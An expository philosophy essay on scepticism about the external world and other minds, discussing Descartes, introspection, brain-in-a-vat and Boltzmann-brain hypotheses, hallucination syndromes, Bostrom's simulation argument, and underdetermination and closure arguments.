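# The problem of other minds and the inference from private experience to an external world

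## What private experience is and what it leaves unproved

The problem of the external world is to explain how anyone can know that something exists beyond their own experience. The problem of other minds is to explain how anyone can know that other beings think and feel. Both arise because a person's evidence about everything else seems to consist of how things look, sound and feel to that person, and things might look, sound and feel the same to someone who was badly mistaken about what lay behind them. Western philosophers usually trace both problems to Descartes' *Meditations on First Philosophy* of 1641. Other traditions have their own versions. For example, the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti wrote a proof of the existence of other minds in the seventh century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*.

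Suppose Ruth is sitting at a kitchen table with a cup of tea in front of her. Her friend Daniel reaches across, touches the cup, pulls his hand back and winces. Ruth experiences a white curved shape against brown, a quick movement, a face tightening and a sharp intake of breath. She also believes that a cup stands on the table, that it has a far side she cannot see, and that it will still be there if she leaves the room. And she believes that Daniel's fingers hurt. If she were dreaming vividly enough, she could have exactly the same experience with no cup there. Even if the cup is there and Daniel's face moves exactly as she sees it move, he could be play-acting and feel no pain.

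Sensory experience is how things look, sound or feel to a subject, whether or not anything outside matches it. The external world is whatever exists independently of the subject's experience, such as tables, stars and bodies, including the subject's own. By this definition, Daniel's pain is part of the external world for Ruth, since it does not depend on her experience of him. Philosophers still treat the question of how she can know about it as a separate problem, because she can see a cup but, on most accounts, not his pain.

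The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* gives the example of someone who guesses that the Milky Way contains an even number of stars. The guess may be right, but the person does not know it, because knowledge requires justification, or good reason to believe something, as well as a true belief. Justification comes in degrees and may fall short of knowledge. Ruth can have good reason to think that Daniel is in pain and still be wrong. When asked whether the number of stars is even, the reasonable attitude is to suspend judgment. A philosophical sceptic holds that this is also the only reasonable attitude towards many things that nearly everyone thinks they know. A sceptic about the external world therefore claims that Ruth should suspend judgment about whether the cup she seems to see is real, not that it is unreal. On this view, the most she can know is something about herself,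 such as that she seems to see a cup.

Ruth does not ordinarily reason her way to the cup. But if she had to defend her belief by citing her experience, she would need a way to infer the cup from the experience. Philosophers commonly distinguish three forms of inference. In a deduction, the premises guarantee the conclusion. For example, if there is a picnic whenever it is sunny, and it is sunny, then there is a picnic. Generalising from instances does not guarantee its conclusion. The sun has come up every day so far, so presumably it will come up tomorrow, but as the Scottish philosopher David Hume pointed out, this assumes that what we have not yet experienced will resemble what we have. Inference to the best explanation means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Anil Gomes, in *Scepticism About Other Minds*, gives the example of concluding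 that the neighbours had a party from the contents of their recycling bin. Scientists' belief in electrons is another example, and it shows that this kind of inference can lead to belief in things nobody can observe.

Ruth cannot deduce "there is a cup" from "I seem to see a cup", because the second statement can be true while the first is false. Generalising from past experience lets her predict only further experiences, such as feeling heat when she seems to touch a steaming cup. To generalise from cup-experiences to cups, she would need past cases in which she had checked the experience against the cup itself, independently of any experience of it, and she has none. She is slightly better off with minds, since she has observed both the wince and the pain in exactly one person, herself. Much therefore depends on whether inference to the best explanation can justify her beliefs about cups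 and other minds, or whether those beliefs need an inference at all.

### In what sense experience is private

Bertrand Russell, in *The Existence of Matter* (1912), imagines ten people round a dinner table. It would be preposterous, he writes, to deny that they see the same tablecloth and the same spoons. Yet each sees the things on the table slightly differently from a different place, and what is immediately present to one person's sight is not immediately present to another's. Russell calls these immediately present colours, shapes and sounds "sense-data" and says they are private to each person.

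"Private" can mean several things here. At the least it means that Ruth's experience is hers and that nobody else has it. It may also mean that she has a way of finding out about it that nobody else has. When Ruth burns her fingers, she can tell that they hurt without observing her own behavior, while Daniel has to go by what she says and does. Philosophers call her way of finding out introspection. A far stronger claim is that introspection is infallible, meaning that if Ruth judges by introspection that she is in pain, then she is in pain. Infallibility is distinct from incorrigibility, which means that nobody else could ever show her judgment to be false. Ruth might be wrong about her pain even if nobody else could prove it.

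Descartes, Locke and Hume all held that at least some judgments about one's own mind are infallible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection*, philosophers and psychologists now almost uniformly reject the general claim that such judgments are infallible. Paul Churchland imagined a captured spy whose torturers press a hot iron to his back nineteen times and then, unseen, use an ice cube. Churchland expects the spy to judge, for a moment, that he is in pain. A defender of infallibility could answer that the spy's expectation gave him a real flash of pain. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson ran a study in 1977 in which people chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and those asked about it denied that it had played any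 part. But they were wrong about what caused their choice, which is different from being wrong about how the stockings looked.

Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) that we make gross errors even about our own current experience, where we had seemed safest from error, and even when we reflect at length in good conditions. Most people, for example, suppose that they see a broad and stable scene that blurs only at the borders. If they hold their eyes still and attend to something away from the centre, they find that the region of clear vision is surprisingly small. A more general objection to infallibility is that if Ruth's pain causes a separate state, her judgment that she is in pain, then a stroke or a neurosurgeon could in principle produce the judgment without the pain. Those who still defend infallibility mostly confine it to judgments that contain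 their own objects. The thought that I am thinking of a pink elephant, for instance, cannot be mistaken, since having it involves thinking of a pink elephant.

In a 2006 draft of the same paper, Schwitzgebel called the view that people start from certainty about their own minds and reason outwards to everything else "almost exactly backward". If he is right, that would seriously damage any attempt to use inner certainty as a foundation for all other knowledge, but it does less to remove the problems of other minds and the external world. The kind of judgment matters here, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection makes clear. The early laboratory psychologists wanted fine measurements, such as whether one sensation was twice as intense as another, and Wilhelm Wundt reportedly gave no credit to observers with fewer than 50,000 practice trials. Philosophers have mostly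 had coarse judgments in mind, such as "I am having a visual experience of redness". Ruth may be very bad at describing the edges of her visual field and still be right that she seems to see a cup. If she could be wrong about even that, she would have more to doubt and no better access to the cup. The two problems arise if her experience could be the same without the cup, and if she finds out about her own pain in a way that she cannot find out about Daniel's. Ludwig Wittgenstein's attack on privacy has a different target, the idea that a word like "pain" could get its meaning from something only one person can inspect.

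### Descartes' three stages of doubt

To find an unshakable foundation for the sciences, Descartes decided to withhold assent from any belief he could find a reason to doubt. Examining his beliefs one by one would have been endless, so he turned to their common source, the senses.

Descartes began with ordinary errors. The senses sometimes deceive us about things that are tiny or far away, but that gave him no reason to doubt that he was sitting by the fire in a winter robe with a sheet of paper in his hands. Then he remembered how often he had dreamt just this while lying undressed in bed, and he could find no sure way to tell waking from sleeping. Even so, he thought, dreams must get their materials from somewhere, as painters who invent satyrs combine the limbs of real animals, or at least use real colours. Two and three also make five whether one is asleep or awake. To unsettle these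 remaining beliefs, he supposed that an all-powerful being had arranged things so that there was no earth and no sky, while everything appeared to him just as it did. Since God is supposed to be good, he attributed the deception to a "malicious demon" instead.

Descartes used the demon to counterbalance the force of habit, without believing in it. He remarked that his old opinions were still very probable and much more reasonable to believe than to deny, though not certain. Sceptics since then have often made the stronger claim that Ruth has no justification at all for believing in the cup. Giving up the search for certainty is not enough to answer that claim.

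The demon could not deceive Descartes into thinking that he existed if he did not, because there has to be someone to deceive. Nor could it make him wrong about how things appeared to him. He might be asleep, and there might be no light, noise or heat, but "I certainly seem to see, hear, and grow warm". He held that an idea taken on its own cannot strictly be false, and that error comes in when he judges that the idea resembles something outside him. The obvious reason for that judgment is that sensations come to him whether he wants them or not, and so seem to have an outside source. He found this reason weak, because dreams also come unbidden, with no such objects present, and some unknown faculty in him might produce the waking sensations too. Even if sensations did come from outside, they need not resemble their causes. The sun looks very small, but according to astronomical reasoning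 it is many times larger than the earth.

Descartes tried to answer his doubt about the material world by first proving that there is a God who does not deceive. Most later philosophers who took up the doubt did not adopt this answer. Russell thought that Descartes had claimed slightly too much even in his starting point, the certainty of his own existence. When Russell looks at his table, it is immediately certain that "a brown colour is being seen", but this does not yet establish a lasting person who sees it.

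Jonathan Vogel's *Is Cartesian Skepticism Too Cartesian?* (2019) answers the common objection that the whole approach is a relic of the theory that we perceive only inner items, such as sensations, and never the cup itself. It separates that theory from what Vogel calls the epistemic priority of experience, the claim that whatever support our beliefs about the external world have comes from experience or from beliefs about experience. Someone can deny that there are any inner objects, hold that Ruth sees the cup with nothing in between, and still think that her experience of seeming to see it is what supports her belief. The priority claim has its own opponents, among them philosophers who think that some beliefs about the world need no support from anything else, but they have to argue against it directly, because it does not depend on inner objects.

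### Why the world comes first, and how other minds differ

Descartes observed that when he looked out of his window, he would ordinarily say he saw people crossing the street, though he saw only hats and coats that might have covered automatons. He was making a point about how much judgment goes into seeing, and he wrote very little about the problem of other minds. But his example shows how someone could doubt that other people have minds without doubting that the external world exists.

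Russell argued that doubt about physical objects leads to doubt about other minds. We have no grounds for believing in other people's minds except those we get from observing their bodies. So if we cannot be sure that objects exist independently of us, we cannot be sure of other people's bodies, and still less of their minds. We would be "left alone in a desert". For the same reason, Ruth cannot begin her reply to the sceptic by pointing out that Daniel sees the cup too. His saying so reaches her as sounds, and she could hear the same sounds in a dream. The testimony of the ten diners is evidence for a common tablecloth only once there is reason to believe that the diners exist.

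This order holds for someone who reasons from their own experience and takes bodies to be material things, but it is not logically necessary. George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century Irish philosopher, denied that matter exists and still believed in other minds. Dharmakīrti, who also denied the external world of material things, inferred other minds from speech and action. Both relied on how other people's bodies appear as evidence for other minds, without assuming that there must be matter behind the appearance.

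Settling whether the external world exists would not settle whether other minds do. Ruth could be sure of the cup, the table and Daniel's hand and still wonder about his mind. If she doubts only what he feels, she faces what philosophers call the thin problem of other minds, which people meet every day. The thick problem is whether he, or anyone else, feels or thinks at all. It can lead to solipsism, the view that nothing exists, or that one can know of nothing, beyond oneself or one's own mind. Cases of pretence raise only the thin problem. As Gomes observes, crediting the idea to Paul Snowdon, Daniel can fake a pain only if he wants to mislead Ruth and has some belief about how to do it, so he must have a mind. To raise the thick problem, one has to imagine that he is a robot, or a body that behaves exactly as he does but has no experience.

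So far the two problems look alike, because in both cases things could seem as they do even if the belief were false. Gomes calls this the problem of error and notes that it arises just as well for beliefs about the past. He locates the special difficulty about other minds in the source of our knowledge. Ruth learns about her own pain by introspection, but she cannot introspect Daniel's. Colin McGinn makes a related point in *Problems of Other Minds*. Dogs have a keener sense of smell than we do, but nobody thinks they are better placed to answer the sceptic about the external world, because sharper senses would not help with that. With other minds, there is the further worry that we seem to lack the right kind of perception altogether.

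In a 1953 essay quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the British philosopher A. J. Ayer distinguished our inability to observe another person's experience from our inability to observe the past. People alive today missed the battle of Waterloo because of an accident of position in time, and there is no contradiction in supposing that they had been there to see it. By contrast, Ayer wrote, "it is not an accident that one is not someone else." Telepathy would not help either, and he called it "no better than the telephone" in this respect. If Ruth came to feel Daniel's pain in her own fingers, the pain would be hers, and she would still have to find out whether he had one like it.

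Ayer's point is that Ruth cannot know Daniel's pain in the way he does. Concluding that she cannot know about it takes a further step, which Gomes lays out as three claims that cannot all be true. The first is that if Ruth knows something, there is some means by which she knows it. The second is that there is no means by which she can know truths about Daniel's mind. The third is that she does know truths about Daniel's mind. A sceptic rejects the third claim. Most other philosophers reject the second, and more of them have looked for the means in inference than in perception.

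## Sceptical hypotheses: deception, hallucination and brain injury

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a sceptical hypothesis by two conditions. If the hypothesis were true, a person would not know something they ordinarily take themselves to know, and they could not distinguish their situation from one in which they did know it. If Ruth believes that a cup is on the table, Descartes' demon hypothesis meets both conditions. The hypothesis that the cup is in the next room meets only the first, because Ruth would notice that the table was empty.

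A sceptical hypothesis can deprive Ruth of knowledge without making her belief false. In the encyclopedia's example, the demon gives a bodiless victim the experience of having her hands in front of her, while dangling some unattached hands there. She correctly believes that there are hands in front of her, but she does not know it, because the hands have nothing to do with why she believes it. She would believe it even if the demon took them away. So a reply to the sceptic has to connect Ruth's belief with the cup, as well as make it likely that the belief is true.

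Some sceptical hypotheses cover all of a person's experience, and others only part of it. Vogel (1993), in *Dismissing Skeptical Possibilities*, calls a hypothesis global if it entails that all of one's sensory experience is inaccurate. He also describes a local case, in which a man called Duke seems to see a rabbit hop by. Duke remembers taking a pill from one of two bottles, one of aspirin and one of LSD, but not which bottle it was. If he took the LSD, the rabbit is a hallucination. He could not find out by looking harder at the rabbit, but he could count the pills left in the bottles or wait until the drug would have worn off. Such checks cannot rule out a global hypothesis, because the bottles, the count and the next day would all be part of the deception.

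Experience could in principle supply evidence for a global sceptical hypothesis. Vogel imagines Frank, who has coherent experiences for a while and then seems to wake up as a strange creature in a laboratory, with equally strange experimenters working on him. Once he gets used to this, he seems to wake up again, and later again. Vogel suspects that Frank should suspend judgment about whether his latest experiences are accurate or none of his experiences ever were. Ruth's experience has no such breaks, so a sceptic who wants to raise a global doubt for her must either do so without evidence or find evidence in experience that seems to be in order.

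### What the scenarios explain and what they presuppose

Sceptics usually present their hypotheses as explanations of experience. Reynolds (2012), in *Effective Sceptical Hypotheses*, thinks that they would otherwise have little effect on us. Telling people that they do not know they have hands troubles them less than suggesting that a demon makes them seem to have hands. The suggestion that Reynolds' neighbour Jeff might somehow be causing all of his experiences is not very troubling either, though it is possible. A demon or a team of alien scientists at least sounds like a cause. Yet Reynolds points out that these hypotheses explain very little. They do not explain why he seems to see books and papers strewn about his desk, whereas common sense explains this by saying that he left them there.

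The dream hypothesis has the advantage that dreams are familiar. It normally presupposes a sleeper, a bed and an earlier waking life, so a dream tonight would be a local deception that ends in the morning. The deception would be global only if Ruth had never been awake, and ordinary dreams lend less support to that possibility because nobody has observed a lifelong dream.

The demon can explain any experience because its power is unlimited, but the hypothesis presupposes a mind with a plan. It removes tables, stars and bodies, but if the external world is whatever exists independently of Ruth's experience, the demon itself is still part of that world. Descartes' other suggestion, that some unknown faculty in him produces his sensations, requires nothing outside him.

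The modern version replaces the demon with a computer. A brain in a vat is a living brain without a body, to which a computer sends the signals that a normal body would send. This gives the deception a mechanism, but it presupposes a good deal of physics and biology: that there are brains and machines, and that experience depends on the signals reaching the brain. If scientists took Ruth's brain out of her body only last night, her memories of cups would still be memories of real cups, so the hypothesis is global only if she has been in the vat all her life. In a computer simulation, Ruth would be part of the program and would not need a brain, but this requires the further assumption that a process in a computer can have experiences. A Boltzmann brain is a brain that forms by chance, with no deceiver or machine behind it.

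### Hallucination and damaged insight

In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who have lost part of their sight see things that are not there, although they have no mental illness. Jones and Moosajee (2025), in *Charles Bonnet syndrome*, attribute it to the brain's tendency to generate visual experiences when it receives less input from the senses. Christoph, Boden and colleagues (2024), in *Epidemiology and phenomenology of the Charles Bonnet syndrome in low-vision patients*, questioned 50 patients at a German eye clinic and found the syndrome in 13 of them. Eight saw animals or animal-like creatures, and six mentioned cats. Six patients saw images that fitted in with their real surroundings, and four saw images that were clearer than their normal sight. Six patients recognised from the start that what they saw was unreal, while another six did not.

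Nielsen, Bjerager and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger group in *Charles Bonnet syndrome in patients referred for cataract surgery*, and found the syndrome in 11 of 391 patients (2.8 per cent) at a Danish clinic. All 11 knew that their hallucinations were unreal, but the researchers diagnosed the syndrome only in people with full insight, so this result can't show how often insight fails. One patient saw a blue wire-mesh fence covering walls and people, including during the interview. Another kept seeing a red dog at the edge of their vision that disappeared when they looked straight at it.

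The German patients who at first took the images for real were in the situation a sceptical hypothesis describes, but only for a time and only for part of what they saw. A patient who can tell at once that the dog is unreal is not in that situation. According to Christoph and colleagues, patients who lack this insight at first usually gain it quickly.

Brain injury can leave people unable to find out that they are mistaken. Maddula, Lutton and Keegan (2009), in *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease*, describe a woman of 83 who went blind after strokes damaged the back of her brain on both sides. She walked into objects, yet she denied that she had lost her sight and gave made-up accounts of her surroundings. This condition, called Anton syndrome, does not always accompany blindness of this kind. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome*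 describes a man of 57 who could perceive only light after his first strokes and did not deny his loss of sight, but developed the syndrome after another stroke five years later. Nobody knows why these patients deny their blindness, according to *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes*, though there are many theories. The patient may have something like visual experience despite being unable to see, or may have no visual experience and believe otherwise. In the second case, the patient is wrong about their own mind as well as their surroundings.

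Some people whose stroke has paralysed one side of the body likewise insist that they can move normally. Simioni, Basilico and Gandola (2025), in *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, note that some even claim to have clapped their hands. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* gives estimates that 20 to 58 per cent of stroke patients are unaware of such a disability, depending partly on how long after the injury doctors ask, and the unawareness can lift within three months. According to *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, patients often deny the paralysis in words but act in ways that show some knowledge of it.

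A person with Capgras delusion is wrongly convinced that an impostor who looks just the same has replaced a husband, a parent or a friend. If Ruth had this delusion, she might see every detail of Daniel's face correctly and still be certain that the man across the table was not Daniel.

These disorders show that people can see clear, detailed images of things that are not there and be fully convinced of something false. Injury can also damage the abilities we would use to catch such mistakes. So Ruth cannot prove that she sees the cup by pointing out how vivid it is or how sure she feels. It does not follow that all experience could be like this. We know that the woman of 83 was blind because doctors examined her and people saw her walk into things, and such a diagnosis assumes that somebody's eyes are working. A patient's failure to notice that something is wrong also does not prove that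 a healthy person cannot tell that nothing is wrong, so a global sceptic has to argue for that separately.

### Bostrom's simulation argument

Most sceptics give no reason to think that their hypothesis is true, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer to giving one. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), he assumes that a computer would have conscious experiences if it copied the workings of a human brain in fine enough detail. He estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations every second, so it could do this in one second with about a millionth of its capacity or less. A civilisation with such machines could run an enormous number of simulations of its own past ("ancestor-simulations").

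Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to reach this advanced stage, which Bostrom calls posthuman. Let *q* be the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and *N* the average number of simulations that an interested one runs. Each simulation contains as many people as the history it copies. On average, then, there are *pqN* simulated populations for every original one, and the fraction *f* of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

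*f* = *pqN* / (*pqN* + 1)

Suppose that only one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, that only one in a hundred of those is interested in running ancestor-simulations, and that each of these runs a million. Then *pqN* is 100 and *f* is 100/101, or about 99 per cent. Because *N* could be far larger than a million, *f* will be close to 1 unless *p* or *q* is extremely small. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations like ours become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations, or almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

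To apply the fraction to Ruth, he needs what he calls a bland indifference principle. If she knows that a fraction *x* of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and has no information about whether she is one of them, her confidence that she is should be *x*. Similarly, he argues, if 60 per cent of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects and Ruth has not been tested for it, she should be 60 per cent confident that she carries it.

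As Thomas notes in *Simulation expectation*, the simulation argument is not an argument that we are in a simulation, because its conclusion leaves open which of the three alternatives is true. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the possibility that we are in a simulation a "substantial probability" but prefers not to name a number. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, traces a figure of about 20 per cent to one of Bostrom's earlier papers.

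*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) corrects a mistake in the original formula, which assumes that civilisations that run simulations have had, on average, as many people in their past as those that do not. If 100 trillion people live in a civilisation that dies out, while another becomes posthuman after only 100 billion people and simulates its history ten times, the formula implies that five people in six live in simulations. The true figure is about one in a hundred. One repair is to assume that the two sorts of civilisation do not differ in size by an astronomical factor, and a limit of a million is enough. The other is to count only people at our own point in history, for instance the billionth-closest person by birth to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor. Each history contains at most one such person, so long histories do not add people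 to the count.

Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, raises a more serious difficulty. Ruth can conclude that *N* would be huge only if she trusts what physicists have found out about the limits of computers. But she can let the fraction *f* settle how confident she should be only if she has no evidence either way about whether she is in a simulation, and so no good evidence that she has real human hands. It would be strange for her to know more about the limits of computing than about her own hands.

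Bostrom replies that the three-way conclusion follows whether or not Ruth is in a simulation. If she is not, her physics is sound and the argument holds. If she is, then one of the three alternatives, that we live in a simulation, is true. Birch had already considered a version of this reply and objected that Ruth's being in a simulation would show only that there is at least one, not that nearly everyone is in one. Perhaps the real limits on computing are so tight that simulating her alone takes a computer the size of a galaxy. What she has learned about *f* would then be like a report that 60 per cent of people carry the DNA, from a source that is reliable only when it speaks to non-carriers. She could not simply adopt 60 per cent as her confidence that she carries it. The reply therefore supports a three-way conclusion, but not the step from the fraction of people who are simulated to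 Ruth's confidence that she is one of them.

Bostrom does not intend this as a sceptical argument. He starts by trusting our ordinary picture of the world and then offers reasons to revise it. The philosopher David Chalmers disputes that people in a simulation would be wrong about their cups and tables, since he holds that a simulated world would be real.

### Boltzmann brains and hypotheses that undermine themselves

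The molecules in a box of gas almost always spread out evenly, because there are vastly more spread-out arrangements than orderly ones. Given enough time, though, they will fall into an orderly arrangement by chance. In the 1890s the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that our part of the universe might be a chance fluctuation of this kind. Arthur Eddington objected in 1931 that small fluctuations are far more common than large ones, so if we owe our existence to a fluctuation, we should expect the universe to contain only enough order for observers to exist. At the extreme, the typical observer would be a lone brain in nearly empty space, with false memories.

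Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, estimates that brains appear by chance in the thin, cold space of the far future at a rate of about *e* to the power of −10⁶⁶, a decimal point followed by more than 10⁶⁵ zeros. If the universe lasts only about as long as it already has, almost certainly none will ever appear. But if it lasts long enough, they will far outnumber ordinary observers. The leading model of cosmology arguably implies that it will last long enough, though Carroll thinks the universe may settle into a state without the fluctuations that produce such brains.

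Looking around does not help. Ruth can see that she has arms and a kitchen, but chance could also produce an observer with arms and a kitchen. Checking again a minute later, when a random arrangement should have fallen apart, would not help either. In a universe of fluctuations, nearly everyone who remembers having just made that check would also be a fluctuation, with a false memory of making it.

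Carroll replies that the theory is "cognitively unstable", meaning that nobody can believe it and also have good reason to believe it. Ruth's grounds for thinking that she is a Boltzmann brain would come from physics, which she learned from books, teachers and instruments. If she is a Boltzmann brain, there were no books or teachers, and her knowledge of physics came together by accident. Carroll does not claim that this proves the theory false, but he recommends giving such cosmological theories a prior probability of zero, or very nearly zero, and looking for better ones.

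Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, argues that no special principle is necessary because ordinary reasoning with probabilities is enough. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, goes further and calls the instability an illusion. He gives an example in which an experience is evidence of its own unreliability. You swallow a pill from what you take to be a bottle of aspirin, then read on the label that it is Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If you took it, you cannot trust the label, and the label seems to be your only reason for thinking that you took it. But suppose you were certain beforehand that the bottle was correctly labelled and that nothing else could be affecting your eyes. If the pill had been aspirin, you would have read "aspirin". So you must have taken Labelscramble, even though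 your reading of the label was a hallucination that happened to be correct.

But if the drug made people see random strings of letters, a readable label would be strong evidence that you had not taken it. Elga applies the same reasoning to Boltzmann brains. Chance could presumably produce a far wider range of experiences than human life does, so an orderly experience like Ruth's is much more probable if she is human. Even if the evidence did favour her being a Boltzmann brain, her reason for thinking so would be that her experience was more likely on that hypothesis, and this reason does not depend on her memories being true.

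The pill case is clear partly because you knew about the bottle before you swallowed anything. Someone who may be a Boltzmann brain has no such earlier knowledge, and has to judge by reason alone how probable various experiences would be. Elga shows that the instability is not inevitable, but he leaves open which rules people should use when they are uncertain which observer they are, and how Ruth should respond to the cosmology.

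In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) disagree about whether the problem is a reason to give up the external world. One defends the view that a person is fundamentally a pattern of information with no location in any universe, and that a law acting directly on such patterns fixes how likely each next experience is. On that view Ruth need not ask which of many identical observers she is, but she loses the external world that was supposed to contain the cup. The other believes in a physical world and raises objections to this solution.

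Doubts based on brain injury only partly undermine themselves. Suppose Ruth has read about Anton syndrome, in which blind people believe they can see, and begins to worry that she has it. If she was already blind, she did not read about it, though Daniel might have told her about it. She can also test her sight by reaching for a cup she seems to see, because doubting her sight gives her no reason to doubt her hearing or touch. Similarly, a patient who keeps walking into furniture has evidence of blindness that does not depend on sight.

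Carroll's argument does not work against the demon hypothesis. A hypothesis can undermine its own support only if it has some, and the sceptic offers no evidence that the demon exists, claiming only that Ruth's experience would be the same if it did. The brain in a vat is slightly more vulnerable, because the idea that signals to a brain could produce experience comes from science, which a brain in a vat would have learned from the computer. But the sceptic can drop the vat and suppose merely that something unknown causes Ruth's experience. Carroll thinks that without a strong reason to believe in a demon, it is natural to assume that our picture of the world is basically accurate, at least for working scientists. Perhaps Ruth could not live or do science in any other way. That would give her a reason to act as if there were no demon, but not the reason to believe there is none that the sceptic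 asked for.

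## The sceptical argument premise by premise

A sceptic starts from claims that most people would accept and concludes that Ruth does not know there is a cup on her table, without giving any evidence that she is a brain in a vat. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes scepticism as the conclusion of a paradox. The argument is deductive, so anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to find a fault in a premise. Philosophers mostly discuss two such arguments, one about how well Ruth's evidence supports her belief in the cup and the other about what else she would have to know if she knew about the cup.

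### Equally supported rivals

Vogel (2003), in *Varieties of Skepticism*, describes an art historian who has to decide whether Rembrandt or one of his students painted a picture. The handwriting of the signature is unusual, and somebody added it well after the painter had stopped work. A few features of the picture are untypical of Rembrandt, but he may have left it unfinished. Both hypotheses explain the evidence equally well. If the historian settles on Rembrandt and happens to be right, she has made a lucky guess, which is not knowledge. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence supports two incompatible hypotheses equally.

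The sceptic claims that Ruth is in the historian's position about everything beyond her own experience. Vogel calls this the Deceiver Argument, and his 2019 version runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever support Ruth's beliefs about the external world have comes from her sensory experience, or from her beliefs about that experience.
2. Her experience supports the belief that there is a cup on the table no better than it supports the cup's vat counterpart, in which there is no cup and she is a brain in a vat receiving the signals that a cup would cause.
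3. If someone's evidence supports two incompatible claims equally well, that person knows neither.
4. So Ruth does not know that there is a cup on the table, and the same goes for her other beliefs about the external world.

For Ruth to know something, Vogel's principle about equally supported rivals requires only that it have more in its favour than its rivals do. This explains why the historian does not know who painted the picture, and it does not require certainty. The principle is easy to confuse with a much stronger one, which Vogel rejects, on which Ruth cannot know something if her evidence is logically compatible with its being false. The stronger principle would rule out all knowledge based on generalising from experience, since every sunrise so far is compatible with there being none tomorrow.

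Some philosophers reject the premise that all support comes from experience. Reliabilists, for example, hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can tell that the process is reliable. Ruth's belief in the cup would then be justified if her eyes and brain work as we think they do. But Ruth wanted to know whether her belief is justified, and on this view she could not find out by thinking about her evidence. Other philosophers argue that the real-world hypothesis explains her experience better than the vat hypothesis does. If explanatory merit adds support beyond what experience provides, they too are denying that all support comes from experience. If it is instead part of how experience supports a hypothesis, they are denying that her experience supports both hypotheses equally.

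The obvious reason to think that Ruth's experience supports the cup and the vat equally is that it is compatible with both. But as Smith shows in *Underdetermination and Closure*, if experience can never favour one claim over another when it is compatible with both, then it could favour the cup over all its rivals only by guaranteeing that the cup was there. Nobody who thinks that we know things about the world would grant that, so the sceptic has begged the question. The principle also fails in ordinary cases. If you throw a fair die and it lands out of sight, you have better reason to think that it shows a number from one to five than that it shows a six, although your experience is compatible with both.

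A sceptic might answer that the vat hypothesis entails Ruth's experience rather than merely fitting it, because part of the hypothesis is that the computer gives her exactly this experience. Smith replies that anyone can make a merely compatible rival entail the experience by adding a description of the experience to it. For example, "The die shows a six, and I seem to have thrown a die" entails that you seem to have thrown a die, but it is less likely to be true than "The die shows a number from one to five, and I seem to have thrown a die".

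Smith is right that two hypotheses can be compatible with the same evidence without being equally well supported by it. But in his die example we know that the six faces are equally likely, whereas Ruth doesn't know how often experiences like hers come from cups and how often from vats. His examples refute the sceptic's general principle, but they don't show what favours the cup, so the sceptic can still ask Ruth what does. That question is weaker than an argument, but Ruth would like to be able to answer it.

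In *Global scepticism, underdetermination and metaphysical possibility*, Moretti argues that when Ruth seems to see a cup, she gets some reason to believe that there is one, and so that there could be one. Her experience gives her no reason to think that a lifelong deception could really happen. So unless being able to imagine such a deception is evidence that it is possible, her experience supports the belief that there is a cup and gives no support to the vat hypothesis. This reply assumes that an experience justifies belief in what it seems to show without help from anything else, which a sceptic will not grant. Moretti also leaves open whether imagination is a guide to what is possible, though he gives reasons for doubting it.

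### Knowing about a hand and knowing about a vat

The other argument is shorter:

1. If Ruth knows that she has a hand, she is in a position to know that she is not a handless brain in a vat.
2. She is not in a position to know that she is not a handless brain in a vat.
3. So Ruth does not know that she has a hand.

The opening premise applies the closure principle, which says that if you know one thing and see that it entails a second, you are in a position to know the second. If you know that a friend is wearing a yellow tie, you surely know that he is wearing a tie. The principle requires you to see the entailment because everything we know has consequences too complicated for anyone to grasp. Not every property of a claim carries over to its consequences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may be surprising that Tomás is taller than his father, but not that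 he is taller than someone.

Many people find it obvious that Ruth does not know that she is not in a vat. A sceptic can argue for this by pointing out that a brain in a vat would have the same experience as Ruth and would not know that it was in a vat. The sceptic then concludes that Ruth does not know that she is not in one. But the brain would lack this knowledge in any case, because its belief that it was not in a vat would be false. Perhaps Ruth's evidence is good enough for knowledge as long as she is not in a vat. Timothy Williamson goes further and denies that the two have the same evidence, because he holds that a person's evidence is whatever that person knows. On this view, if Ruth has ordinary knowledge, such as that she has hands, she has evidence that the brain lacks, so her position is better. But this does not show that she has ordinary knowledge, and a sceptic would first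 ask for a reason to think that she does.

The underdetermination argument assumes that Ruth must have more reason to believe in the cup than in the vat, whereas the closure argument assumes that she must know the vat hypothesis to be false, which is harder. So denying the closure principle for knowledge may not answer the underdetermination argument. Vogel points out that one could give up that principle and still hold that knowing something requires a non-arbitrary reason to reject whatever is incompatible with it.

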